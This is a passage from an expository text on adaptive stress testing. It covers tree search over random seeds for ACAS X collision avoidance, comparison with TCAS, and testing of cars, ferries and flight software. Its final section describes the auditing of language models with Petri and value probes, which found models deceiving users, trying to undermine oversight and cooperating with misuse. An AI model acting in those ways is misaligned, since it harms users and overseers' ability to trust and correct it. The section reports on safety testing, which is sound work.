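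The first version of the reward did not include miss distance. Every safe run scored minus infinity, whether it was a near miss or a harmless flight, and Lee and colleagues observed that the search was therefore largely random sampling. They added miss distance to the reward for all their ACAS X experiments.

Miss distance can rank runs in the wrong order, because a near collision depends on horizontal and vertical distance separately. The aircraft must be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. If one aircraft passes 150 feet directly above the other, the miss distance is smaller than if they pass 520 feet apart at the same height. Yet the second pair needs to move only just over 20 feet closer to count as a near collision, while the first needs more than 50. The robustness measure for this rule takes the larger of the two distances in excess of their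 limits, so it would rank the runs correctly, with scores of 50 for the first pair and 20 for the second.

### Choosing seeds instead of manoeuvres

Simulators produce random events with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. In adaptive stress testing, the searcher chooses a seed at each step, and the simulator turns it into a manoeuvre.

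Suppose the searcher sends the seeds 17, 4 and 92. The simulator seeds its random number generator with 17, draws the pilots' manoeuvres for the first second from the radar-based model, and moves the aircraft forward. It then does the same with 4 and 92. After each step it returns the likelihood of the manoeuvres it drew, whether a near collision has occurred, and the miss distance.

To try a different third step, the searcher restarts the simulator and sends 17 and 4 again. This returns the aircraft to the same positions and restores the memory of both copies of ACAS X. The list "17, 4" can therefore identify that situation in the search tree. Each node stands for one exact situation, as in Go, so the searcher does not need the beliefs about hidden states that poker requires.

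Apart from how it adds new branches, the search is ordinary MCTS with UCT and random-seed rollouts. It also saves the complete list of seeds whenever a run gets the highest score so far, because the best run often includes a random ending that the tree does not store. A developer can later replay these seeds to reproduce the failure. But UCT still uses average scores, so a branch with one failure among many safe runs may look unpromising, as traps do in chess.

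Setting one random seed is usually easy, whereas saving and restoring the state of a large simulator can take a lot of programming, because the simulator may consist of many separate modules, each with its own memory. Random seeds also produce manoeuvres at the frequencies set in the model, so the random part of a run looks like ordinary flying.

The disadvantage is that a seed's number doesn't describe the behavior it produces. Seed 18 is no more likely than any other seed to produce a turn like seed 17's, so a searcher that finds a promising turn can't deliberately try a slightly sharper one. It can only try more seeds. The method also fails if the seed doesn't control all of the simulator's randomness. For example, if a simulator runs several processes in parallel and their timing affects the result, the same seeds may lead to a different situation.

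### Progressive widening

The number of possible seeds is practically unlimited. Because UCT tries every branch before repeating one, it would draw a new seed for the first step in every round and never return to a promising one, so the search would amount to random sampling.

Progressive widening limits how quickly new branches appear. If the searcher has visited a situation $N$ times, it may draw a new seed there only while the number of seeds already tried is below

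$$k N^{\alpha}$$

Otherwise it has to reuse one of them. Lee and colleagues set $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$. After 100 visits, the limit is $0.5 \times 100^{0.85} = 0.5 \times 50.1$, or about 25 seeds. The same calculation for other numbers of visits gives:

| Visits to the situation | Limit on seeds | Average visits per seed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 25 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 177 | 5.6 |
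| 2,000 | 320 | 6.3 |

The searcher thus keeps adding seeds while improving its estimates of the old ones. A larger $\alpha$ would give more variety but less reliable averages.

With these settings, the search is better suited to failures that build up from several mildly unusual manoeuvres, each of which it can find and keep, than to failures that need one very rare manoeuvre. Suppose a near collision requires a manoeuvre that the model produces once in a thousand draws. If the manoeuvre has to happen in the first second, a search with 2,000 rounds draws about 320 seeds at that point and has a 27 percent chance of finding it. If it has to happen later, at a point the search visits 100 times, the chance is only about 2.5 percent.

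### What the search found

Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds of the search from each of 100 two-aircraft starting points and found near collisions from 18 of them. They also ran 1,000 rounds from each of 100 three-aircraft starting points and found near collisions from 25.

In the two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found no near collisions, even with about 40 minutes per encounter on a laptop. The tree search, given the same computing time, found more near collisions as that time increased.

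The 18 percent is not a failure rate for ACAS X, because the starting points were already dangerous and the searcher then chose the most harmful manoeuvres it could find. The 25 percent isn't directly comparable with the 18 percent, because the three-aircraft encounters began with all the aircraft on a circle, flying toward its centre.

Random sampling also works better on a larger scale. The 2020 article cites a study of nearly 6 million simulated encounters in which the probability of a near collision with ACAS X was 0.00017. That would be about 1,000 near collisions if every encounter had equal weight. The advantage of the search is that it can look for a likely way for one particular encounter to end in a near collision.

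Many of the failures involved delays in pilot response. In one, ACAS X advised the first aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before its pilot responded, so the first aircraft began its climb from below the other. ACAS X reversed its advice, but the pilot took another three seconds to respond, and the near collision occurred 36 seconds into the encounter. The aircraft had also been turning toward each other, which left less time to recover.

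In other cases, a pilot manoeuvred hard in the wrong direction before obeying the advisory, or an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived toward another as they were about to pass. ACAS X could handle most of the wrong-way manoeuvres unless they were very aggressive. Making it intervene earlier would prevent some of the failures caused by sudden climbs or dives, but it would also produce more alerts in harmless encounters, so not every failure on the list means the system should be changed.

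Lee and colleagues sorted these failures into groups by hand. NASA has since released AdaStress, an open-source program that combines the search with decision trees to find patterns that explain the failures.

For the 82 two-aircraft starting points without a failure, it is unclear whether a near collision was impossible or the search was too short to find one. Katz and colleagues emphasize that, for this reason, stress testing gives no guarantees. ACAS X also went through large random simulations, mathematical verification of parts of its logic, and flight tests, including 279 scripted encounters between real aircraft. Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the developers, and the results became part of the case for certification.

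### A coordination fault among three aircraft

The clearest fault in the system's own logic appeared with three aircraft. When two aircraft are in conflict, their systems exchange messages so that one climbs and the other descends. With three aircraft, each pair coordinates separately.

Suppose aircraft A must pass above B and C, and B must pass above C. A climbs and C descends. B receives conflicting messages to stay below A and above C, so it stays level while the others pass above and below it. The system normally resolves conflicts this way.

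Now suppose the plans are for A to pass above B, B above C, and C above A. Each plan is consistent for its pair, but the three cannot all be carried out, and every aircraft receives conflicting messages. In the encounters the search found, ACAS X told all three aircraft to follow the same climb rate. They obeyed and kept getting closer horizontally without gaining any vertical separation. In one example, a near collision occurred 38 seconds into the encounter.

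The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it, so the search did not discover anything new. But it found a real design fault without any information about how the coordination worked, which is good evidence that it can find others. Unlike many of the two-aircraft failures, this one occurred while the pilots were following their instructions.

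### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

A developer who replaces an old system also wants to know whether the new one fails in situations that the old one handled. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues extended the method to this question in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. They ran two copies of the simulator, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and gave both the same seeds, so the two encounters were identical until the systems gave different advice.

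At the end of a run, the searcher receives the usual final reward for ACAS X minus the same reward for TCAS. If "safe" means a miss by 900 feet, the possibilities are:

| With ACAS X | With TCAS | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Near collision | Safe | $R_E + 900$ |
| Safe | Safe | 0 |
| Near collision | Near collision | 0 |
| Safe | Near collision | $-R_E - 900$ |

The searcher also receives the log-likelihoods from both simulators, which still steers it toward ordinary flying. The same tree search works because the pair of simulators behaves like one larger simulator with a single seed.

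The researchers also kept the ten best runs from each search instead of one. They added a strong penalty for runs in which a pilot accelerated hard against an advisory, because the developers knew about those failures and wanted to see different ones.

The search covered 2,700 starting points with 3,000 rounds each. It found 28 runs, from 10 of the starting points, in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. When the researchers swapped the systems, they found 39 runs from 22 starting points in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not.

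It is better to compare the numbers of starting points, because several runs from one starting point may be small variations on a single failure. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about one time in 20, so this result alone is only moderate evidence that ACAS X is safer. Large random simulations also support that conclusion, with 17 to 54 percent fewer near collisions under ACAS X, depending on the set of encounters.

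ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which avoids needless alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one failure, each aircraft was moving vertically toward the other at more than 70 feet per second, so a five-second delay would close more than 700 feet of the height between them. ACAS X told them to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could. It then strengthened its original advice, which brought them back together. In the same encounter, TCAS issued no advisory and the aircraft passed safely.

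In one encounter where TCAS failed, two aircraft approached head-on at almost the same height. TCAS issued its advisories just as the aircraft crossed, so obeying them brought the aircraft closer. It then reversed the advisories, but the pilots responded with a delay, so the aircraft crossed twice more. The third crossing was a near collision. ACAS X issued its advisories slightly earlier and did not change them.

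Differential testing also has weaknesses. The reward rises by the same amount whether the ACAS X aircraft come 100 feet closer or the TCAS aircraft move 100 feet further apart, so a higher reward does not always mean that the search is closer to a failure. Also, once the two systems give different advice, the same seed may produce different manoeuvres in the two simulators, so some of the difference in outcome could come from the manoeuvres rather than the advice.

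The comparison also took 8,100 hours of processor time, with three hours on one processor for each of 2,700 starting points. That is about 810 hours for each starting point from which only ACAS X failed. Testers have since applied adaptive stress testing to cars, flight management systems and ships, as in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

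### How likely the failures are

Lee and colleagues give a likelihood of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ for the encounter in which the aircraft crossed during the pilot's delay. This number is a probability density, because the manoeuvres are continuous quantities, such as a turn rate, and any exact value of a continuous quantity has a probability of zero. A density has to be multiplied by a range of values to give a probability, so the figure does not mean that the encounter has a chance of about one in 190 quadrillion.

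A density also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a vertical speed follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second. The density at the peak is about 4 when speed is measured in metres per second, and about 0.04 when the same speed is measured in centimetres per second.

This does no harm when the searcher compares runs of equal length, because a change of unit multiplies all their densities by the same factor. But a run stops when a near collision occurs, so the density of a run that fails later is a product of more factors. Two failing runs might have the same density over the first 36 seconds, after which one ends and the other continues for 12 more. If each extra second contributes a factor of 4, the longer run appears about 17 million times as likely. If each contributes a factor of 0.04, the shorter run appears more likely, by an even larger ratio. The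 choice of unit can therefore determine which failure the search reports as the most likely.

A single high-density run may also matter less than a large group of similar runs with lower densities, since the group may have a higher total probability. Lee and colleagues describe their figures only as an unnormalised measure of likelihood. Estimating how often a system fails requires other methods.

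Even a correctly calculated probability would be only as accurate as the model of the pilots. ACAS X issues traffic alerts that warn pilots about nearby aircraft well before the first resolution advisory, but the simulator left out the effect of these alerts. A pilot who knows about another aircraft is less likely to climb or dive into its path, so failures that begin with a sudden manoeuvre are rarer in reality than in the simulator.

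Other simplifications may have hidden failures. The simulated sensors had no noise, unlike real ones, and the simulated pilots always obeyed an advisory after the delay. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction instead of the conflicting advisory from TCAS. The search could not have found that kind of accident because no seed would make a simulated pilot disobey.

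## Cars, ships and flight computers: searching when each run is expensive or gives no hint

The searches of ACAS X used 2,000 runs from each of 100 starting points, or 200,000 runs in all. On one machine, that many runs would take about 56 hours at one second each, or about 139 days at one minute each.

Detailed car simulators can be slower still. In *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), each run took about 30 seconds for two scenarios in one accurate simulator, and more than five minutes for a highway scenario in another. At five minutes each, 200,000 runs would take about two years.

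A tester with 100 machines could search all the scenarios at once. The runs within one scenario are harder to divide up because MCTS uses each result to choose the next run, and 2,000 one-minute runs take 33 hours one after another. The tester may also have to repeat the search whenever the target changes. To shorten the search, the tester can use fewer runs, skip part of each run, or move some runs to a faster simulator.

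### Training a policy to choose the disturbances

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the tree search with a neural network that learns which disturbances to choose. They tested the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. They modified it to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle. The simulated car approached a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. At each step, the network chose how the pedestrians accelerated and how much error to add to the car's sensor readings of their positions and speeds.

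MCTS chose random seeds, as it had for ACAS X. The network received the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car and returned an average value for each disturbance. The program then drew the disturbances from a bell curve around those averages. After each batch of runs, training made high-scoring disturbances more likely.

A score of 0 means a collision in which the pedestrians walked exactly as expected and the sensors made no errors. Less likely collisions have lower scores:

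| Scenario | Steps simulated, MCTS | Score, MCTS | Steps simulated, network | Score, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 metres from the lane's centre | 491 million | −131 | 800,000 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 metres from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | −38 | 800,000 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

The network found more likely failures than MCTS in all three scenarios, partly because a seed sets every disturbance at once, so MCTS could not remove small sensor errors that contributed nothing to the collision. Without those errors, MCTS would have scored −71, −15 and −104, still lower than the network.

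The savings in computation are less certain. Koren and colleagues say that the network needed less than 1 percent of the steps that MCTS did, but in the second scenario it needed 43 percent. They also multiplied the average step count for MCTS by 100 to reflect the steps needed for confidence in the result. Without that factor, MCTS used 18,500 steps in the second scenario, far fewer than the network, although it still used more in the other two. The network also had access to the positions of the car and the pedestrians, which MCTS did not.

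In the first and third scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision. The second scenario exposed a fault in the target, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road.

Failures of the Intelligent Driver Model are easy to find. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The Intelligent Driver Model collided in 40 percent of random runs. The commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 random runs, which took 26 hours.

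A trained policy did much better at finding failures. After 1,000 training runs, which took about nine hours, it caused a collision in 94.6 percent of 300 further runs. The nine hours don't include tuning, for which Warner and colleagues first tried 15 combinations of settings with 300 runs each, or 4,500 runs in total. Two of the four learning rates they tried produced collisions in only 3 percent of runs.

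The policy's collisions were also variations on a single pattern. Its reward was higher for more likely failures but included no bonus for new kinds of failure, so training did little to push it toward them.

To find more varied failures, the researchers used a diffusion model, a network that generates data by gradually removing noise from random values. In each round, the model proposed sequences of sensor errors, and the researchers retrained it on the 30 percent that brought the vehicles closest together. The final model caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more likely and more varied than the trained policy's. In four, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid colliding, and the researchers attribute the other five to the planner. Each collision cost about 52 cents in computing, compared with 2 cents for the trained policy.

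The simulated sensor errors came from a safety specification instead of measurements of real sensors, so neither method's collision rate indicates how often the truck would crash on the road.

### Skipping the start of each run

Lytskjold and Mengshoel, in *Speeding up Adaptive Stress Testing*, kept the tree search but made it simulate less of each run. They developed their algorithm, MCFS-AP (Monte Carlo forest search with action pruning), to test the collision avoidance system of an autonomous ferry, milliAmpere2. It works much like a game program that makes a move and then searches again:

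1. It does a fixed number of MCTS runs from the start of the scenario.
2. It commits to the most visited first disturbance and discards the other branches.
3. It saves the simulator's state after that disturbance, and starts the next set of runs there.
4. It repeats this until it is close to the end of the scenario, then starts a new tree from the beginning.

Two neural networks, modelled on AlphaZero's, learn from the finished trees. One chooses disturbances during rollouts by imitating those that earlier trees visited most in similar situations. The other predicts how well a disturbance will score, and the selection step adds this prediction to the UCT formula. The networks affect which branches are discarded only indirectly, by influencing the visit counts on which that decision is based.

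Lytskjold and Mengshoel compared five versions, building 200 trees with each and using 9,000 runs per tree:

| Version | Trees that found a collision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary MCTS | 71 (35.5%) |
| Pruning only | 59 (29.5%) |
| Pruning and value network | 41 (20.5%) |
| Pruning and rollout network | 74 (37%) |
| Pruning and both networks | 78 (39%) |

The difference between 71 and 78 could easily be chance. To keep the runs short, the comparison also used a very simple simulator, in which the target sails in a straight line and never reacts. It therefore measured how well each version steers one vessel into another, which is easier than finding a fault in a system that tries to avoid collisions.

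The value network seems to have made the search worse when used alone. One possible reason is that the selection formula always gives the network's prediction the same weight, so a wrong prediction keeps distorting the search however many runs contradict it. In AlphaZero's formula, by contrast, the prior's influence fades as visits accumulate. A network trained on few failures is especially likely to be wrong about them. If it steers runs away from a promising branch early, pruning removes the branch and the search cannot return to it in that tree.

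Saving the simulator's state had a clearer benefit. In a detailed simulation of the ferry, 440 runs took 413 seconds without saved states and 227 seconds with them. With saved states, the first runs simulated all 25 steps and the last ones only three, so the average run was a little over half the full length. The same proportional reduction would shorten a 56-hour search to about 31 hours.

The detailed simulator also produced a more informative failure. Another vessel turned sharply while the delay in the ferry's sensors kept changing. The ferry miscalculated the other vessel's course and sped up. By the time the danger was clear, the ferry was moving too fast to stop.

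The traffic simulator SUMO can save and restore states. In *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, Li, Deng and Sun (2026) used it to run MCTS in simulated Hong Kong traffic. The searcher steered one vehicle, and 85 percent of searches ended in a collision, compared with 76 percent when the score included no terms for smooth and realistic driving. The other vehicles followed SUMO's standard driver models, so these collisions are scenarios on which a driving system could be tested, but they do not yet show a fault in one.

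### From a crude simulator to an accurate one

In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first trained a policy to find a collision in a crude simulator, which might leave out the cameras, round off positions or use longer time steps. They then used the backward algorithm to look for a similar collision in an accurate simulator.

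The algorithm starts the accurate simulator ten steps before the end of the failing run and trains a policy to cause a collision from there. Whenever the policy succeeds, the starting point moves back four steps, until the policy can cause a collision from the beginning of the run. Each stage is fairly easy because the policy has already learned to cause a collision from the previous starting point. Since the policy can also try other disturbances, it may find a collision even if the original sequence no longer causes one.

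If the starting point moves back five times in a row without a collision, the algorithm rejects the failure as a product of the crude simulator. Rejecting a failure should often take little computation, because the first attempts simulate only the last few steps.

The researchers tested this at the crosswalk with several pairs of simulators. The table gives the number of steps needed to find a collision:

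| How the crude simulator differed | Crude steps | Accurate steps, backward algorithm | Accurate steps, direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps five times as long | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Positions and speeds rounded to one decimal | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| No filter for noisy measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| No simulated laser sensor | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

In the first three cases, Koren and colleagues also tried starting from the policy trained in the crude simulator. This reduced the number of steps in the accurate simulator to 15,230, 2,840 and 2,750. At other times the old policy found no failure where a new one did, possibly because it had stopped exploring. They recommend trying the old policy first, then a new one if that finds no failure.

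They also used NVIDIA's DriveSim, an industrial simulator, and found a collision in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, the 800,000 steps that the first crosswalk policy needed would take 82 days. But they were again testing the modified Intelligent Driver Model, so the result is weak evidence of how many steps a commercial planner would need.

The method assumes that failures in the accurate simulator have a counterpart in the crude one. Sorokin and colleagues measured how often two simulators agreed by running 592 scenarios in both. They used two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, each with its own pair of simulators. The simulators agreed on 78.5 percent of the Autoware scenarios and 62.3 percent of the FrenetiX ones, but mostly because neither reported a failure. Both reported a failure in only 1.7 percent of scenarios, so more than nine in ten of the failures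 appeared in just one simulator. (The paper says the crude simulators missed failures more often than they invented them, but its precision and recall figures imply the opposite.)

Sorokin and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict whether the two simulators would agree on a scenario. If it is confident that they will, the scenario runs in the crude simulator, and otherwise in the accurate one. An evolutionary search generates the scenarios. The table gives the average number of failures per search that the accurate simulator confirmed:

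| Scenario and search time | Crude only | Accurate only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing, 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Vehicle cutting in, 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Highway lane change, 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 44 |

The classifier explains only part of this improvement. In the highway scenario, SimFusion found 2.7 times as many failures as the accurate simulator alone, but only 22 percent more than a version that chose the simulator at random.

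In the pedestrian scenario, SimFusion needed 44 seconds per failure, compared with 142 for the accurate simulator alone. That excludes the 7.4 hours it took to collect training data for the classifier. Including those hours raises SimFusion's figure to 62 seconds if they are spread over six searches, and to about 152 if the tester runs only one, which is slightly slower than using the accurate simulator alone.

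SimFusion still misses failures when the classifier is wrong. The researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the crude simulator and reran them in the accurate one. In the pedestrian scenario 20 percent failed, and in the highway scenario 16 percent did.

Even an accurate simulator produces some failures that come from the simulator rather than the system being tested. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) compares searches that use one simulator with searches that use several, in tests of lane-keeping systems. The share of failures that were valid, meaning that they did not depend on the choice of simulator, was 47 percent with one simulator and 70 percent with several.

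### Flight plans that give a result only at the end

With some systems, the searcher can observe nothing until a run is complete. For example, the trajectory predictor in an airliner's flight management system takes a whole flight plan, including waypoints and winds, and calculates a detailed path. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested a predictor still in development. They looked for turns whose stated length did not match the length implied by their angle and radius.

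The researchers treated each of 12 waypoints as one step in a search tree. At each step, the searcher chooses a seed, which sets the next waypoint and the wind. The predictor runs only once, when the plan is complete. Running it on unfinished plans would have been possible but would have taken much more computation.

They also changed the rollouts. Halfway through the plan, a rollout uses the best seed found so far instead of a random one, so promising choices get more trials.

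In 5,000 runs, this tree search found 4,394 failures and random sampling found 5. Sampling from a database of real routes, which the developers normally search for failures, found none. The tree search found its first failure at run 61 and random sampling at run 128, so most of the tree search's advantage came later, from returning to failures it had already found. Many failures involved two identical waypoints in a row, and some differed only slightly from one another, so the predictor has far fewer than 4,394 separate faults.

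The scoring could also steer the search away from mild failures. A safe run scores $\log p - d$, where $p$ is the likelihood of the plan and $d$ is the miss distance. A failing run, for which $d$ is negative, scores $100 \times (\log p - d)$. Suppose two plans both have a $\log p$ of −200. The first is safe, with a miss distance of 400, and scores −600. The second produces an error twice as large as the limit, which gives a miss distance of about −69 and a score of $100 \times (-200 + 69)$, or −13,100, so the search would prefer the safe plan. The multiplier works as intended only when the error is large enough to make the sum positive, as it was for the severe failures that Moss and colleagues describe.

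### Why rewarding likely disturbances can lead away from failures

Miss distance guided the flight-plan search even before it found its first failure. Without such a measure, the usual reward for likely disturbances can make the search worse.

Suppose that every safe run ends with a penalty of 100,000 points, and that a collision requires several unlikely disturbances whose penalties total 15 points. A safe run with ordinary disturbances scores −100,000, while one that includes most of the unlikely disturbances but stops just short of a collision scores about −100,015. If the searcher trains on these scores before it finds a collision, it learns to avoid the unlikely disturbances and becomes less likely to find one than it was at the start.

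A miss-distance term prevents this if its weight is large enough. At 10,000 points per metre, ending half a metre closer to the pedestrian gains 5,000 points, far more than the penalty for the unlikely disturbances.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, looked for a method that does not need a miss distance. They adapted an algorithm that Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, had developed for video games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to complete several tasks before scoring any points. Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached and returns to them:

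1. It picks a situation from the archive, favouring those with a high estimated value and those it has seen or picked less often.
2. It replays the stored disturbances that led there.
3. It continues from that point with random disturbances.
4. It adds any new situations to the archive. If it reaches a known situation with a better score or in fewer steps, it replaces the stored route.

Koren and Kochenderfer compared three searchers at the crosswalk, giving each 100 iterations:

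| Scenario | Miss distance in the reward | Steps per run | Trained policy | MCTS | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 50 | Collision | Collision | Collision |
| Medium | No | 50 | None | Collision | Collision |
| Hard | No | 100 | None | None | Collision |

The hard scenario is the same as the medium one except that its time steps are half as long, so the searcher must make twice as many choices. Go-Explore was the only method that succeeded in the hard scenario, but it did not find the most likely failures in the other scenarios. The trained policy did best in the easy scenario, and MCTS did best in the medium one.

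The researchers then used the backward algorithm to make each failure more likely, and it worked in every case. This stage used batches ten times as large as those in the search, so it might take too long in a slow simulator.

The archive can also lose useful information. To avoid relying on the simulator's hidden state, Koren and Kochenderfer identify a situation only by the step number and a rounded version of the latest disturbance. Two runs with completely different histories can therefore count as the same situation, and the archive keeps only one of them. If it discards the one that could have led to a failure, the search has to find that history again.

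### Signals from people and from known failures

People can sometimes recognise danger that a simple distance measure misses. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) asked people to label moments in simulated highway driving as dangerous or safe, then trained a neural network on the labels and used its predictions in the reward for MCTS.

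The network makes several predictions for each moment, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The reward during a run is

$$(1 - \sigma^2)\,\beta\mu + \sigma^2 h$$

where $\beta$ is a constant and $h$ is a hand-written measure that uses the distance to the car ahead. If the predictions disagree, the variance is high and the reward relies more on $h$.

The target was a trained driving policy, and the searcher controlled the eight nearest vehicles, which had five possible actions each and so 390,625 combinations at every step. Du and Driggs-Campbell judged safety by a published set of driving rules. In one of two test scenarios, the median share of unsafe moments in a failing run rose from 21 percent with the distance measure alone to 32 percent with the labels. The labels thus led the search to runs with more dangerous driving, but the experiment did not measure whether it found failures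 in fewer runs. The new reward also leaves out likelihood, so the search no longer aims for the most likely failure, and it does not reward situations that people wrongly consider harmless.

The researchers also tried using the target's own value estimates, treating a moment as critical if the best action was much better than the average one. This helped only slightly. The measure rates a moment as critical when a car is driving safely between two others, because one action is good and several are terrible. It gives a low rating to the moment just before an unavoidable collision, when all the actions are equally bad.

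Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, calculated a signal by working backwards from failures. Let $v(s)$ be the probability that a run will fail from state $s$. It is 1 in a collision and 0 if the run has ended safely. For any other state,

$$v(s) = \sum_x p(x \mid s)\, v(s')$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows disturbance $x$. The searcher then chooses each disturbance with probability $p(x \mid s)\,v(s')/v(s)$.

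Suppose another car brakes with probability 0.01. The chance of a collision is 0.5 if it brakes and 0.001 if it does not. Then $v(s)$, the overall chance of a collision, is $0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001$, or about 0.006, and the searcher makes the car brake with probability $0.005/0.006$, or about 83 percent. With exact values, every run would end in a failure, and each failure would appear in proportion to its real probability. The searcher would find a variety of failures as well as the most likely one.

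This requires a simulator whose full state is visible, and few enough states to calculate a value for each. Corso and colleagues used 900 states per vehicle, so a pair has 810,000 combined states and five vehicles have about 590 trillion. They therefore calculated values for the target paired with each of the other vehicles, and trained a network to combine these values. The method found more failures than the alternatives they tested, with both two and five vehicles.

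The values calculated from pairs of vehicles can miss failures that involve three or more vehicles at once, like the three-aircraft coordination fault in ACAS X. The network would have to learn about such a failure from runs of the full scene.

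## Auditing language models: searching a tree of conversations

Some failures of language models appear only after several turns of conversation. For example, a model may question a user's delusion at first and agree with it ten messages later. Testers look for such behaviour with audits, in which a second language model, the auditor, plays the user in a conversation with the model being tested, the target. A third model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores how strongly the target showed the behaviour.

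An audit has the same parts as a test of a car or an aircraft system. *There are Levels to It* (2025) describes it as a Markov decision process, and so do Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*:

| Part | In an audit |
|---|---|
| State | The conversation so far |
| Action | The auditor's next message |
| Transition | The target's reply, which is partly random |
| Reward | The judge's score |

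Each message the auditor might send, together with the target's reply, is one branch of a tree. A chat model's next reply depends only on the text before it, so a tester can easily return to an earlier node by resending the stored text, without replaying seeds as the ACAS X tests had to. But because the replies are random, a message that produced a failure once may not produce it again.

The number of possible messages is practically unlimited, so the search has to choose among a few that the auditor proposes. These proposals narrow the search, as the policy network does in Go.

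### Petri: the auditor decides when to go back

*Petri* (2025) is an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The tester writes a seed instruction, which briefly describes a scenario and what to look for. The auditor then invents the user and the setting, including any tools the target can use and the results those tools return. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different message. At the end, the judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user.

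This is a depth-first search. The auditor follows one line of conversation at a time, and the only evaluation function is its own reading of how the conversation is going. Early versions rarely rolled back. When the target refused a request, the auditor usually asked again in a similar way or applied more pressure, which led to more refusals. Anthropic rewrote the auditor's instructions to encourage earlier rollbacks, but still warned users to expect some poor decisions.

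In a first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models, with five models taking turns as auditor and judge. The audits found deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with misuse. The judges' scores were fairly noisy, with a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85 when the same judge scored a transcript twice. GPT-5 rated several OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did.

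Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, has taken over Petri's development. The tool now has more than 170 seed instructions and allows 30 turns per audit by default, according to Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*. The auditor still decides when to roll back.

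### Crediting the turns that lead to a failure

Jao and Lampinen took this decision away from the auditor. They wanted a value function that could recognise a promising conversation before the target misbehaved, so they first had to give each turn in a set of past audits a value. If $r_t$ is the judge's score for turn $t$, from 0 to 1, the value of that turn is

$$V_t = r_t + 0.9\,V_{t+1}$$

and the value of the last turn is simply its score. Suppose the judge gives three successive turns 0, 0.1 and 0.8. Working backwards:

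1. The third turn is worth 0.8.
2. The second is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.
3. The first is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.738.

The first turn gets a high value because of what it led to, although the target had done nothing wrong yet.

Where a past audit tried several continuations from the same point, the formula must combine their values into one number. Jao and Lampinen tried both the average and the maximum. If a harmless turn has one continuation worth 0.8 and another worth 0, its value is 0.36 with the average and 0.72 with the maximum. The maximum keeps a rare failure visible, whereas averaging hid traps in chess. But the maximum also keeps any score that is high only because the judge made a mistake.

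The formula adds scores, but Jao and Lampinen measure an audit's success by its highest score. A conversation that scores 0.4 on all three turns has a value of 0.4 + 0.36 + 0.324 = 1.084 at the first turn. That is well above 0.738, although the conversation's highest score is only half as large. A search guided by these values may therefore favour long stretches of mild misbehaviour over one serious lapse.

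### Reading the value from inside the target

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word) in the text it processes. Earlier studies found that a weighted sum of these activations can indicate some things about a model's state, such as whether it is being deceptive. Jao and Lampinen used such sums to predict the judge's output later in the conversation.

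For each turn, they averaged the activations of one layer over all the tokens in the auditor's message and the target's reply. This gives a vector $h_t$, and the estimated value is

$$\hat{V}_t = w^{\top} h_t$$

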